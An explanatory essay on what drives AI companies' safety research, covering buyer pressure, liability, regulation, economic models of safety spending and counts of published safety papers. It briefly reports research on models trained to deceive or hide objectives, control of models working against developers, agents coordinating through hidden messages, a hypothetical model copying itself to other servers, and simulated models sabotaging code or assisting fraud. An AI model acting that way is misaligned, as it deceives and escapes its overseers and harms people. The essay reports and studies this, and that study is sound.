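# What safety research AI companies do for customers and what they do for the law

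## How buyers, reputation, lawsuits and laws reach a research budget

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the harm that an AI system may do. It includes testing a particular model before its release and longer projects on how to make models in general behave as their developers intend. Universities and government institutes do some of this work, but much of it has to happen inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because outsiders often cannot access the newest systems or afford to rebuild them. These companies could spend the same money on making their products faster or cheaper, so it matters why they spend it on safety and whether their reasons affect which risks their researchers study.

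*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, lists three outside incentives: market forces, liability law and regulation. Market forces include two separate pressures, buyers and reputation, because a company can lose a customer who has examined its product and can also lose its good name among people who have never used it. There are therefore four pressures in all. Buyers ask for safety before they sign a contract. Reputation suffers when the public learns of a failure. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Regulation imposes mandates, which are legal duties to test, assess or report whether or not any harm has occurred. Research is market-driven if buyers, reputation or the prospect of a lawsuit prompted it, and mandate-driven if a mandate did.

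### From the source to the research team

Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their accounts. Its procurement staff ask each bidder how often its assistant invents an answer, and a bidder without a good figure loses the sale. The bidder's salespeople report the loss to the managers who plan the next version. Those managers set a target for invented answers, and a research team gets people and computing time to meet it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this process formally.

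Some evidence suggests that companies do work this way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of "responsible AI" work, a wider category that includes fairness and transparency as well as safety. In several of those studies, teams became more eager to invest once customers showed concrete interest. The review also includes practitioners' warnings that arguments from profit tended to produce surface compliance. And buyers who cannot tell a safe model from a risky one have no reason to pay more for the safe one. Askell and colleagues expected buyers to usually be in this position as systems grew more complex.

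Concern for reputation can lead a company to fund safety research even when no contract requires it. Suppose a parent finds that a homework chatbot has given a child instructions for a dangerous dare, and a newspaper prints the exchange. Executives want to know how often this happens, but nobody knows, so a research team has to build a test to find out. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract customers and talented staff, and may reduce the damage to the company if its model is later involved in a large incident. It also notes that some kinds of research may interest the public more than others. If so, concern for reputation will favour research on harms that reporters can show to readers.

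In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used the chatbot on Air Canada's website and read that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page of the site ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. That award is too small to justify funding a research team, but a company's lawyers can multiply it by the number of customers who might read the same wrong answer and compare the total with the cost of a fix. If the company bought its chatbot from a developer, it can demand a better one or leave, so the lawsuit may also put pressure on the developer. It is unclear whether that happened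 here, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

A legal mandate reaches researchers differently, through the company's lawyers and managers. For example, a law might entitle loan applicants to an explanation when a lender's AI system turns them down. The developer's lawyers would translate the law into a list of tests and documents, managers would add the list to the release schedule, and researchers would have to deliver by the deadline. If they failed, the company would face a fine, or a regulator would refuse the release. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them.

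Companies may research explainability because of regulation or because customers want it, so the topic alone doesn't show what prompted the work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists explainability as work that regulation might prompt. The 2026 review of industry practice cites a study in which it gained support inside companies once managers could see that customers wanted it.

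### Why liability sits with the market pressures

Lawsuits are part of the law, but this section groups them with buyers rather than with statutes because of when somebody checks. Shavell (2012) points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that inspectors enforce a fire code whether or not there has been a fire, while a court considers whether a restaurant was negligent only after one.

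In Shavell's example, a restaurant fire does $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers costing $2,000 cut the long-term risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. If the owner is liable for the harm, sprinklers reduce expected damages from $4,000 to $1,000, so the owner saves money by installing them and no official has to order it. Under a fire code, the owner installs the same sprinklers because an inspector will otherwise impose a penalty. Under liability, the owner decides which precaution is worth buying, while under a fire code the authority decides. Like the liable owner, an AI company that fears lawsuits picks the research that will save more in damages than it costs, much as it picks the research that will win customers.

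The price is often too low. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The cost to society is x + p(x) · h. The two agree only if victims always sue and the firm can pay in full. With the restaurant's numbers, if one victim in four sues, expected damages fall from $4,000 to $1,000 and the sprinklers no longer pay for themselves. An owner with only $30,000 in assets has at most $1,200 at stake and will not buy them either.

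For the leading AI companies, the lack of lawsuits probably matters more than a lack of assets to pay damages, except in a catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought the largest technology firms could survive a $20 billion liability but that many AI startups might not. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. The concern about startups no longer applies to at least one of them, Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public.

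A mandate works even if nobody sues, but the regulator usually knows less about a firm's risks than the firm does. In the 1983 model, the regulator therefore sets one standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell concluded that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation. The model covers precautions in general, so applying it to research is a further step, but a plausible one. A legal list of tests will get every company to run those tests, but it may miss a hazard that only one company's researchers know about.

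### Harm to people outside the sale

Buyers can only press for protection against harms they notice and bear themselves. Third-party harm, which economists call a negative externality, falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers had a reason to want good brakes, but a failure could also have injured pedestrians, who had no say in which car anybody bought.

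Air Canada's chatbot is at one end of the range. The airline put it on its website and paid for its mistake, so it has every reason to want a more accurate one. If a stranger uses a general-purpose model to help build a biological weapon, an airline that licenses the same model suffers no more than anyone else. Even an airline that cared about the public would achieve little by changing supplier, because one contract barely alters the danger.

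Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by how much. A customer's loss may be small, as when a user follows a model's bad advice and comes to minor harm, or very large, as when a firm's AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a core platform. An outsider may suffer a small harm when a model reproduces their copyrighted text. For a large harm to outsiders, Trout imagines a model that is still in testing, and so has no buyers yet, copying itself to other servers and committing several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

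In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a market failure. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when someone uses a system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the harm to the victim isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Bengio and colleagues are also unsure that lawsuits will correct the problem. Developers, application builders, deployers and users share the responsibility, and a victim may be unable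 to connect the harm to any particular design choice, which in Shavell's terms means that q is low. The argument about incentives is strong, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much research companies leave undone.

One reply is that safety for buyers and safety for everyone often rely on the same techniques. A business does not want an AI agent using its computers for tasks that nobody assigned, if only because it would have to pay for them, and the same behaviour in a more capable system would be an early sign of losing control over it. Research that prevents unassigned tasks may also help prevent that loss of control. Trout accepts much of this, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over competitors, so competition should lead companies to fund a great deal of work on the frequent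 accidents that cost customers money.

Trout does not think the commercial incentive for safety research extends to rare catastrophes, because the benefit to any one company is too uncertain to give it an advantage in sales. The evidence that companies actually neglect these risks is weaker than the argument that they would. Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples included more common problems such as biased decisions. The survey measures opinion, which is only indirect evidence of neglect. Still, the commercial incentive seems more likely to produce general safety methods than tests for rare catastrophes. A method for training a model to refuse requests may work equally well on refund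 fraud and on pathogens, but somebody has to decide to build the pathogen test and hire biologists to check it, and customers such as airlines won't ask for that.

### What prompted a piece of research

Yet companies do some of this work. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Fear of losing sales seems unlikely to have driven that decision. The developers may have feared a scandal or future laws, or had motives unrelated to outside pressure.

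The most obvious other reason companies fund safety research is that founders and staff care about the outcome. To study a pessimistic case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies seek only profit. They said they did not believe this, and warned that treating companies this way could make it true. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* leaves values out of its analysis, partly because it is unclear which research topics they would favour and partly because companies may become more profit-driven as the stakes rise. Both approaches are reasonable, but neither shows that values are unimportant. Safety research may also help with recruitment. If good researchers prefer to work at a company that takes safety seriously, the benefit to hiring can justify the cost of a safety team. Some safety work also makes a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which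 people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as safety research and is now central to how companies make their models useful.

Four tests help to separate these explanations, though all can mislead. The first is timing. Research that began before a law existed cannot have been a response to the law in force, but it may have been a response to the draft or an attempt to prevent the law. Research that began afterwards may already have been planned. The 2025 safeguards appeared while most risk management was still voluntary and a few governments were starting to write parts of it into law, so their timing is consistent with almost any of the explanations.

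The second is the reason the company gives, which depends on the audience. Anthropic's share filing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz thought the same filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Reasons given inside a company are not much more reliable. Many practitioners in the 2026 review said one of their main ways to persuade leadership was to talk about customer trust, brand and future legal risk. An internal memo that cites customers may therefore come from someone who would have wanted the research anyway. Interviews can uncover some of the reasons a memo leaves out. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), researchers asked 16 people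 from 13 companies, found partly through personal networks, what had worked in the past. Such interviews are useful for learning how advocates think they won, but they are poor evidence of how often advocates lost or whether the company would have acted without them.

It is usually more informative to check whether companies that were not under the pressure did the same research. If a developer with no European customers runs the same test as one that must satisfy European law, the law is probably not the whole explanation. Such comparisons are difficult because few companies build the most capable models, most of them sell in many countries, and they read and copy one another's published work.

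The last test is whether the work stopped when the pressure eased. If it did, that is strong evidence that the pressure was sustaining the work. If the work continued, that is weaker evidence that the pressure wasn't sustaining it, since much of the cost of a safety test comes at the start and a company may keep running one that it would never have built unprompted. Work can also stop when no outside pressure has obviously changed. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team, which Trout describes as its only team working on how to control future superhuman systems. Trout sees this as a sign that competition crowds out such research. But outsiders would see much the same thing if the research had depended on a few people who wanted to do it, and they had left or lost the argument.

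## An economic model of safety spending by AI suppliers and their business customers

Researchers can rarely observe how much safety work a company would do if its buyers were the only pressure on it. They can work this out with an economic model, but only for an imaginary company whose sole aim is profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October 2026 by Nikita Tsoy of the research institute INSAIT in Sofia, models one supplier of a language model and several competing businesses that use it.

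Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or loses reputation. The supplier loses nothing directly, so it gains from safety only because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them fewer accidents.

The game has four stages. The supplier first decides how much safety work to do on its model. Each agency then negotiates a fee for access. Next, each agency decides how much safety work to add to its own version, for example by training it on questions from its customers. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand. At each stage, everyone anticipates what the others will do later, so the supplier chooses its safety work with the fee negotiation in mind.

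### How much a client spends

An agency's cost per booking is

c = a + b / n^β

The constant a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including any accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The avoidable accident cost starts at b and falls as n, the amount of safety work behind the chatbot, goes up. The exponent β measures how quickly it falls. With β = 1, doubling the work halves this cost. Tsoy takes this shape from research on how models' errors shrink as their training data grow. The supplier's work also counts towards n, but at a discount, because it isn't specific to travel. With one choice of discount, 10,000 of the supplier's training examples are worth 100 of the agency's.

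The agency adds safety work until one more unit would cost more than it saves, which happens when the total reaches

k = (β b A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of safety work and A is the profit the agency loses when its cost per booking rises by one. Large agencies have a large A, because they pay the accident cost on many bookings. If the supplier has already done part of the work, the agency only does the rest.

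For example, suppose that β = 1, bA = 10,000 and λ = 1, with money in thousands of dollars, and that the supplier contributes too little to matter. An agency that does k units of safety work then loses 10,000/k to accidents and spends k on preventing them. The agency stops at 100 units, where it loses 100 and spends 100, because 200 is the lowest total cost it can reach. The total would be 227 at 60 units and 217 at 150.

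### Competition and bargaining

Competition pushes agencies to spend more on safety than is best for their combined profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, so the agency can sell more, but some of those sales come from its rivals and add nothing for the agencies as a group. With five agencies whose services are halfway interchangeable (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the best level for industry profit is about 65 units instead of 100, by Tsoy's formulas. This is overspending only from the industry's point of view, because the best level is about 104 if travellers' benefit from lower prices counts too. More competitors don't always mean more safety, since each new agency leaves the others with fewer bookings, so A falls and each agency does less safety work.

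The supplier, on the other hand, may spend too little. Its safety work improves the model for every agency, but it keeps only the share of the gain it can negotiate in fees. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and agree on a flat subscription, that share is half. At the discount described above, the supplier then buys a quarter of the number of training examples that would maximize industry profit, assuming the agencies still do some safety work themselves. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid the supplier to do more, but each negotiates separately, so they don't make such a payment.

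It's less clear that the supplier's underspending makes the chatbots less safe. As long as the agencies top up the supplier's work, they bring the total to k however much the supplier did, so underspending makes safety more expensive without reducing it. The chatbots end up less safe only if the supplier should have gone beyond k.

Bargaining also limits what a court can achieve by shifting liability between the two companies. If the developer of a chatbot like Air Canada's had to pay half of the airline's damages, the model predicts that the developer would recover the money through a higher fee and that neither company would do more safety work. (Tsoy assumes here that the two companies negotiate over safety work as well as the fee.) An entirely new liability could raise safety spending if training prevents most of the accidents it covers. Otherwise, it mainly makes the product less profitable,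 which gives both companies less reason to invest in the product.

### Legal minimums

A law that requires 60 units of safety work changes nothing in the example, because the agency already does 100. A minimum of 150 makes the agency spend 50 more and saves it about 33 in accident costs, so it ends up about 17 worse off if the fee and its rivals' behavior stay the same. If the law binds all five agencies, none gains an advantage over the others, and each loses about 36 before fees adjust.

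More generally, Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for finished products never reduces safety work by the supplier or its clients, although a very strict one may lead clients to give up on AI. A minimum for the supplier's model can't reduce total safety work either. But clients respond by doing less, so the total rises only if the law makes the supplier exceed the level of safety that clients would have reached anyway.

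So far a strict minimum seems not worth its cost, but these calculations leave out harm to third parties. For example, a small hotel may lose guests because chatbots wrongly tell travellers that it has closed. Tsoy does not model such harm, but the example can include it if we assume that it is three times the agency's own accident loss and that the same safety work reduces both. The total cost to society is then 40,000/k + k, which is lowest at 200 units. The agency still stops at 100 because its own costs have not changed.

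| Units of safety work | Agency's accident loss | Agency's total cost | Harm to outsiders | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 167 | 227 | 500 | 727 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| 150 | 67 | 217 | 200 | 417 |
| 200 | 50 | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| 400 | 25 | 425 | 75 | 500 |

The minimum of 150 still costs the agency about 17, but it now spares outsiders 100, so society is about 83 better off. A minimum can also be too strict. One of 400 units leaves society no better off than with no law and more than doubles the agency's costs.

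A fine equal to the outsiders' harm would also bring the agency to 200 units, and the regulator wouldn't need to know that 200 was the right number. The agency would prefer the legal minimum, because with the fine it pays 400 in total instead of 250. The fine works only if the agency can afford it.

The example keeps sales constant, which is an important assumption. In an appendix on harm to consumers, Tsoy shows that counting this harm doesn't always justify more safety work. Safety work lowers costs, so more people use the product, and each use carries some harm that training can't remove. If most of the harm is the kind training can't remove, the harm from extra use can outweigh the benefit of the safety work.

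### When a weak rule reduces safety

The minimum of 60 neither helped nor hurt in the example, but Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a rule this weak can make products less safe than they would be with no rule.

In the simplest version of the model, a supplier brings a product to some level of safety and a single client raises it further. Each pays the square of what it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. Revenue equals the final level of safety. If the two split the revenue equally, the client adds 0.25 regardless of how much the supplier added. The supplier also adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 and each makes a profit of about 0.19.

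If the law requires the client's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, the supplier can stop doing safety work, because the client must reach 0.49 by itself or earn nothing. The client accepts this because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The supplier's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety in the same way, and one just above 0.375 could reduce it by almost a quarter.

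Laufer and colleagues tested whether the problem goes away when the two companies can negotiate their shares of the revenue before they invest. In 49,686 simulated games, they found cases of backfiring under all three bargaining rules they tried. Rules that bind both companies can do much better. If the supplier must reach 0.5 and the client must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would gladly have agreed to these levels without a law, but neither could have trusted the other to meet them.

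Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's squared costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two of these assumptions seem to matter most. One is how clients respond when a supplier neglects safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the client normally adds the same amount of safety whatever the supplier does, so a supplier that neglects safety ends up with a worse product and less revenue. A legal minimum removes that penalty by forcing the client to fill the gap. Tsoy's clients fill the gap without a law because they are aiming for a total of k, so a minimum below k doesn't change what they do.

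The other difference is how the supplier gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the supplier takes a share of revenue and bears none of the client's compliance costs. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates its fee after finishing its own safety work, and a client offers less if it still has a lot of safety work to pay for. Either of Tsoy's assumptions is probably enough to prevent backfiring as long as clients do some of the safety work themselves.

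Neither paper tests its assumptions against real contracts. A large bank that negotiates its own terms probably resembles Tsoy's clients. A small business that pays a listed price can't pass its compliance costs back to the supplier, so it may be closer to the client in the earlier model. Weak rules aimed at such businesses therefore deserve more suspicion.

### Catastrophes, enforcement and the choice of subject

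Tsoy restricts the model to fairly minor errors and excludes catastrophic risk. This is reasonable because the accident formula assumes that losses shrink smoothly as developers collect more examples, and nobody can collect thousands of examples of a catastrophe. In the model, a second supplier lowers fees by giving clients an alternative, but the amount of safety work stays the same. These results about competition may not apply to catastrophic risk.

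Competition between suppliers looks much worse in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models AI companies that race for commercial leadership and share the risk of a disaster. Each additional company gives all the others more reason to hurry. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three companies race. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance to about 54%, while a common rule that slows all three lowers it to about 4%. The 75% comes from a published scenario and is not an estimate, so the comparison between the two policies is more informative than the exact figures.

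Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, a disaster would end the profits of both competing firms, and if the danger is high enough, the firms can hold back without any law. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest systems from its rival for a while. But in both papers, companies choose how fast to develop AI while the amount of safety research is fixed in advance, so neither paper explains who would pay for research on catastrophic risks.

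Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure the true chance of an accident and fines large enough that everyone complies. That might be realistic for wrong answers about refunds, since an auditor can ask a chatbot thousands of questions. For harms that are rare or hard to measure, a company might meet the minimum of 150 with 100 units of useful work and 50 units of paperwork, which would raise its costs without making anyone safer.

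The model's most important limit for comparing markets and mandates is that it measures the amount of safety work but not its subject. An appendix allows for several kinds of safety, each with its own accident cost, and Tsoy finds that the same results hold for each kind separately. Clients will therefore pay nothing for work on a hazard that costs them nothing, because b is then zero and so is k. A law that only sets a total amount of safety work wouldn't fix this. The minimum of 150 helped outsiders because the same work protected both them and the agency. If the danger to outsiders were instead that the AI model might help somebody build a weapon, the agency could comply by spending another 50 on preventing its own booking errors. Outsiders would be no safer, and society would be about 17 worse off. The law would have to specifically require research on preventing the model from helping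 to build weapons.

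## What the companies publish, by count of papers

Published papers are the easiest evidence to get on which hazards AI companies study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, counts the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to help governments and charities avoid paying for work that the companies would do anyway. It includes only technical research on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help with large-scale misuse, which leaves out much of the work on everyday harms such as offensive answers.

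Delaney and colleagues went through the three companies' websites by hand and searched a public archive for papers with safety-related terms in the title. They counted papers that appeared between January 2022 and July 2024 and either were on a company's website or had a first author who worked at one of the companies. They sorted the resulting 80 papers into the categories that best fitted their titles and abstracts, then forecast how much attention each category would get over the next few years.

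| Topic | Papers | Share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% | Stays well studied |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% | Stays well studied |
| Robustness (behaving reliably on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% | Stays well studied |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stays well studied |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
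| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some growth |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 | 3% | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stays neglected |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Stays neglected |
| Control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer) | 0 | 0% | Some growth |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | 0% | Stays neglected |

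The forecasts are based on companies' incentives to research each topic, namely whether the work would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make their models more useful.

Research on human feedback does all three. A model that learns from people's ratings is less likely to insult a user and embarrass the company, and less likely to produce hate speech or criminal advice that a law might prohibit. Above all, it is much more helpful, because it responds to what the user meant. These benefits come mainly from methods that companies can use right away. "Debate", in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, belongs to the same category but offers a company much less in the short term.

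Research on model organisms does almost nothing for customers or for a company's legal position. A model organism, named after the mice and other animals that biologists study in place of humans, is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, to test whether their safety methods can detect or remove it. Customers have no use for such a model, and the findings are unlikely to improve the company's products. News about the research could alarm the public or give legislators a reason to regulate. In court, it could make the company look more negligent by showing that it knew about the danger.

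Interpretability fits the scheme less well. Most customers can't see progress in it, yet it accounted for almost a quarter of the papers. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of these, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that the company's history and values might explain this better than incentives all three companies share.

Companies have strong incentives to research safety evaluations, but not necessarily to make them strict. The EU's AI Act was already going to require such tests, and a company that develops its own can make them easy to pass. A legal requirement could therefore lead to more papers on testing without making the tests stricter.

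### Harm from products already in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a wider definition of safety that includes harm from products people already use. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. For most comparisons, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' employers.

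The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended, both of which happen mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on ethics and bias, meaning unjustified differences in how a model treats different groups of people. This is roughly what one would expect if buyers set the agenda, since a biased hiring tool mainly harms the applicants, not the employer who pays for it. But OpenAI may never have done much research on ethics and bias. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), which analyses 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications, finds that the vocabulary of safety and risk dominated both, while ethics was marginal throughout.

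Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance, on misinformation and persuasion, and on business liabilities such as copyright violations and invented facts. Papers on these topics made up 4% of the companies' papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the universities' (217 of 3,578).

The figures sound worse than they are, because they are shares of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The search also relied on short lists of words, such as "hospital" and "clinician" for medicine, so it could have missed a paper about diagnosing patients. The count left out system cards, in which developers report their tests of a particular model. Commercial motives are probably not the whole explanation, since universities don't sell chatbots and their share is hardly higher. Strauss and colleagues also blame an intellectual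 tradition that emphasises unlikely catastrophes, and point out that outside researchers can rarely get data on how people use AI products.

The companies published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, and the universities published 28. Relative to total output, the companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as the universities. On misinformation, the companies published 8 papers and the universities 53, which is about a third of the universities' rate. A business that buys a chatbot is harmed when the chatbot invents an answer, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who are not customers. These differences fit the economic argument, though the numbers are small and other keywords might change them.

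### Deskilling and addiction

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that some harms to customers get little attention, including deskilling (the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to AI) and addiction to chatbots. They searched the technical reports and system cards of seven leading families of models, released from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and violent, sexual or illegal content were concerns from the beginning, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years. The documents gave far less attention to the effects of heavy use on people's minds.

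The pattern is similar at leading AI conferences. Chalkidis and Søgaard found 10 papers on cognitive or mental health among about 18,000 from these conferences in 2025. They found only two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

There is some evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's skills and make them emotionally dependent on it. In one study, doctors who had become used to AI assistance during colonoscopies became worse at performing them without it. In another, with 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood the code less well. A four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users found that people who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, although lonely people may simply use it more. There are still no good data on how common addiction to AI is.

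OpenAI collaborated on the ChatGPT study, so at least one company has looked at the problem. A count of papers at AI conferences is likely to miss such research because it is closer to psychology and medicine, so the count is better evidence that the conferences neglect the subject than that companies do.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, and say that their list depends heavily on their own perception. Companies study what the law already covers and what makes a product feel trustworthy. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and universities follow the industry's lead. These harms are also hard to detect, because a user's growing dependence doesn't show in a single answer the way an insult does.

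Companies may even benefit commercially from the harm, because someone who is slowly forgetting how to write may be delighted with the product and use it more. A bank, by contrast, soon notices when its assistant invents account balances. Chalkidis and Søgaard want assistants to ask users more questions and sometimes encourage them to stop. They see no economic reason for a company to encourage users to stop, so they also call for regulation. A regulator would still need a test for dependence before it could require companies to run one.

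### How the 2024 forecast turned out

The forecast was wrong about model organisms, at least at Anthropic. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists about 60 pieces of research from October 2024 to July 2026, and at least seven use models with a deliberate flaw. In March 2025, for example, the company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective to study whether audits could uncover it. That November it used a varied set of dishonest models to test methods for detecting lies and drawing out honest answers. In March 2026 it released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, for comparing auditing methods.

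Delaney and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach, might continue it even against the company's incentives. Their forecast was mainly about companies in general, and a list of one company's work cannot show whether the others changed course.

Conference papers don't show much change. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 3 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about model organisms. But each paper could have only one main topic, so a study that used a flawed model to test a new detection method might have counted as interpretability. The figures also cover the whole field, not just companies, which often publish on their own websites instead.

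Multi-agent safety has grown less. Delaney and colleagues counted no papers on it in 2024 but acknowledged that this was too low. Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between AI systems and had helped to develop Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation, but the search missed such papers, for example because the first author worked elsewhere. Anthropic has since listed one clear example, an April 2026 study of teams of AI agents. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of that month's research, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents using the same model, because responsibility was spread among them. Silva's classification contains 19 papers on multi-agent safety.

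The need for such research has become more obvious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as increasingly powerful and common, and the safety practices around them as immature. The 2024 report expected companies to hold back because nobody knows whom to blame when several developers' systems cause harm together. Anthropic's study doesn't really contradict this, since its agents worked as a team towards a common goal, and one customer could buy such a team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers the harder case of agents that belong to different organisations. It considers dangers such as agents coordinating through hidden messages, and advises organisations that deploy agents.

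Safety by design still seems to be neglected. It means looking for kinds of AI that are safer from the start, for instance because a mathematical proof limits the risk. The closest work on Anthropic's list confines dangerous knowledge to particular parts of a model, so that the developer can remove those parts or switch them off. This could prevent some misuse, but it is ordinary machine learning without a proof, and it has more in common with unlearning, which was forecast to grow. The largest investment that Delaney and colleagues mentioned in 2024 was £59 million from a British government agency for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Agent foundations, a more theoretical branch of safety by design, accounts for 37 papers in Silva's data.

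The forecast was more accurate about control research. No company paper fell into that category in 2024, but Anthropic has since published several studies of how to catch or contain a model that is working against its developer.

None of the four outside pressures explains the growth in research on model organisms well. An airline choosing a chatbot is unlikely to ask for research on models that lie on purpose. European law might have encouraged the later work, because developers that must assess their models need reliable ways to audit them. But Anthropic published its first prominent study of this kind in January 2024 and another that December, before the EU's Code of Practice explained in July 2025 how developers could comply. Anthropic may have anticipated the law, but its competitors could have done the same.

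According to the 2024 analysis, concern for reputation should have discouraged the work. Yet in the summer of 2026 Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers, including its own, and published cases in which models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. As a warning, it cited a real incident in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Publishing such findings may hurt a company's reputation with the public but still help it recruit researchers. The most likely explanation is that people at Anthropic wanted to do this research and that more capable models made it seem urgent, but papers alone can't confirm this.

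### What the counts leave out

The number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition of safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard found more than 2,000 in 2025, about 12% of their sample. Silva chose a narrower definition and found 1,282, or 6.4% of a sample of similar size.

The counts also depend on where one looks. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A reader then pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on its separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had probably missed. Another objection of this kind concerned the 2024 count. In the discussion under *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader estimated that the data missed about half of Google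 DeepMind's interpretability work in the period. One of the researchers replied that the file contained provisional categories which they had later corrected, but this did not address whether papers were missing.

Quality is even harder to count. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the organisms. Readers could therefore learn less from ten papers on badly made models than from one on a good model. Papers also don't show how much a company spent. A company might pay biologists for months to run one test and report it in a few pages of a system card, but publish a full paper on a cheap experiment.

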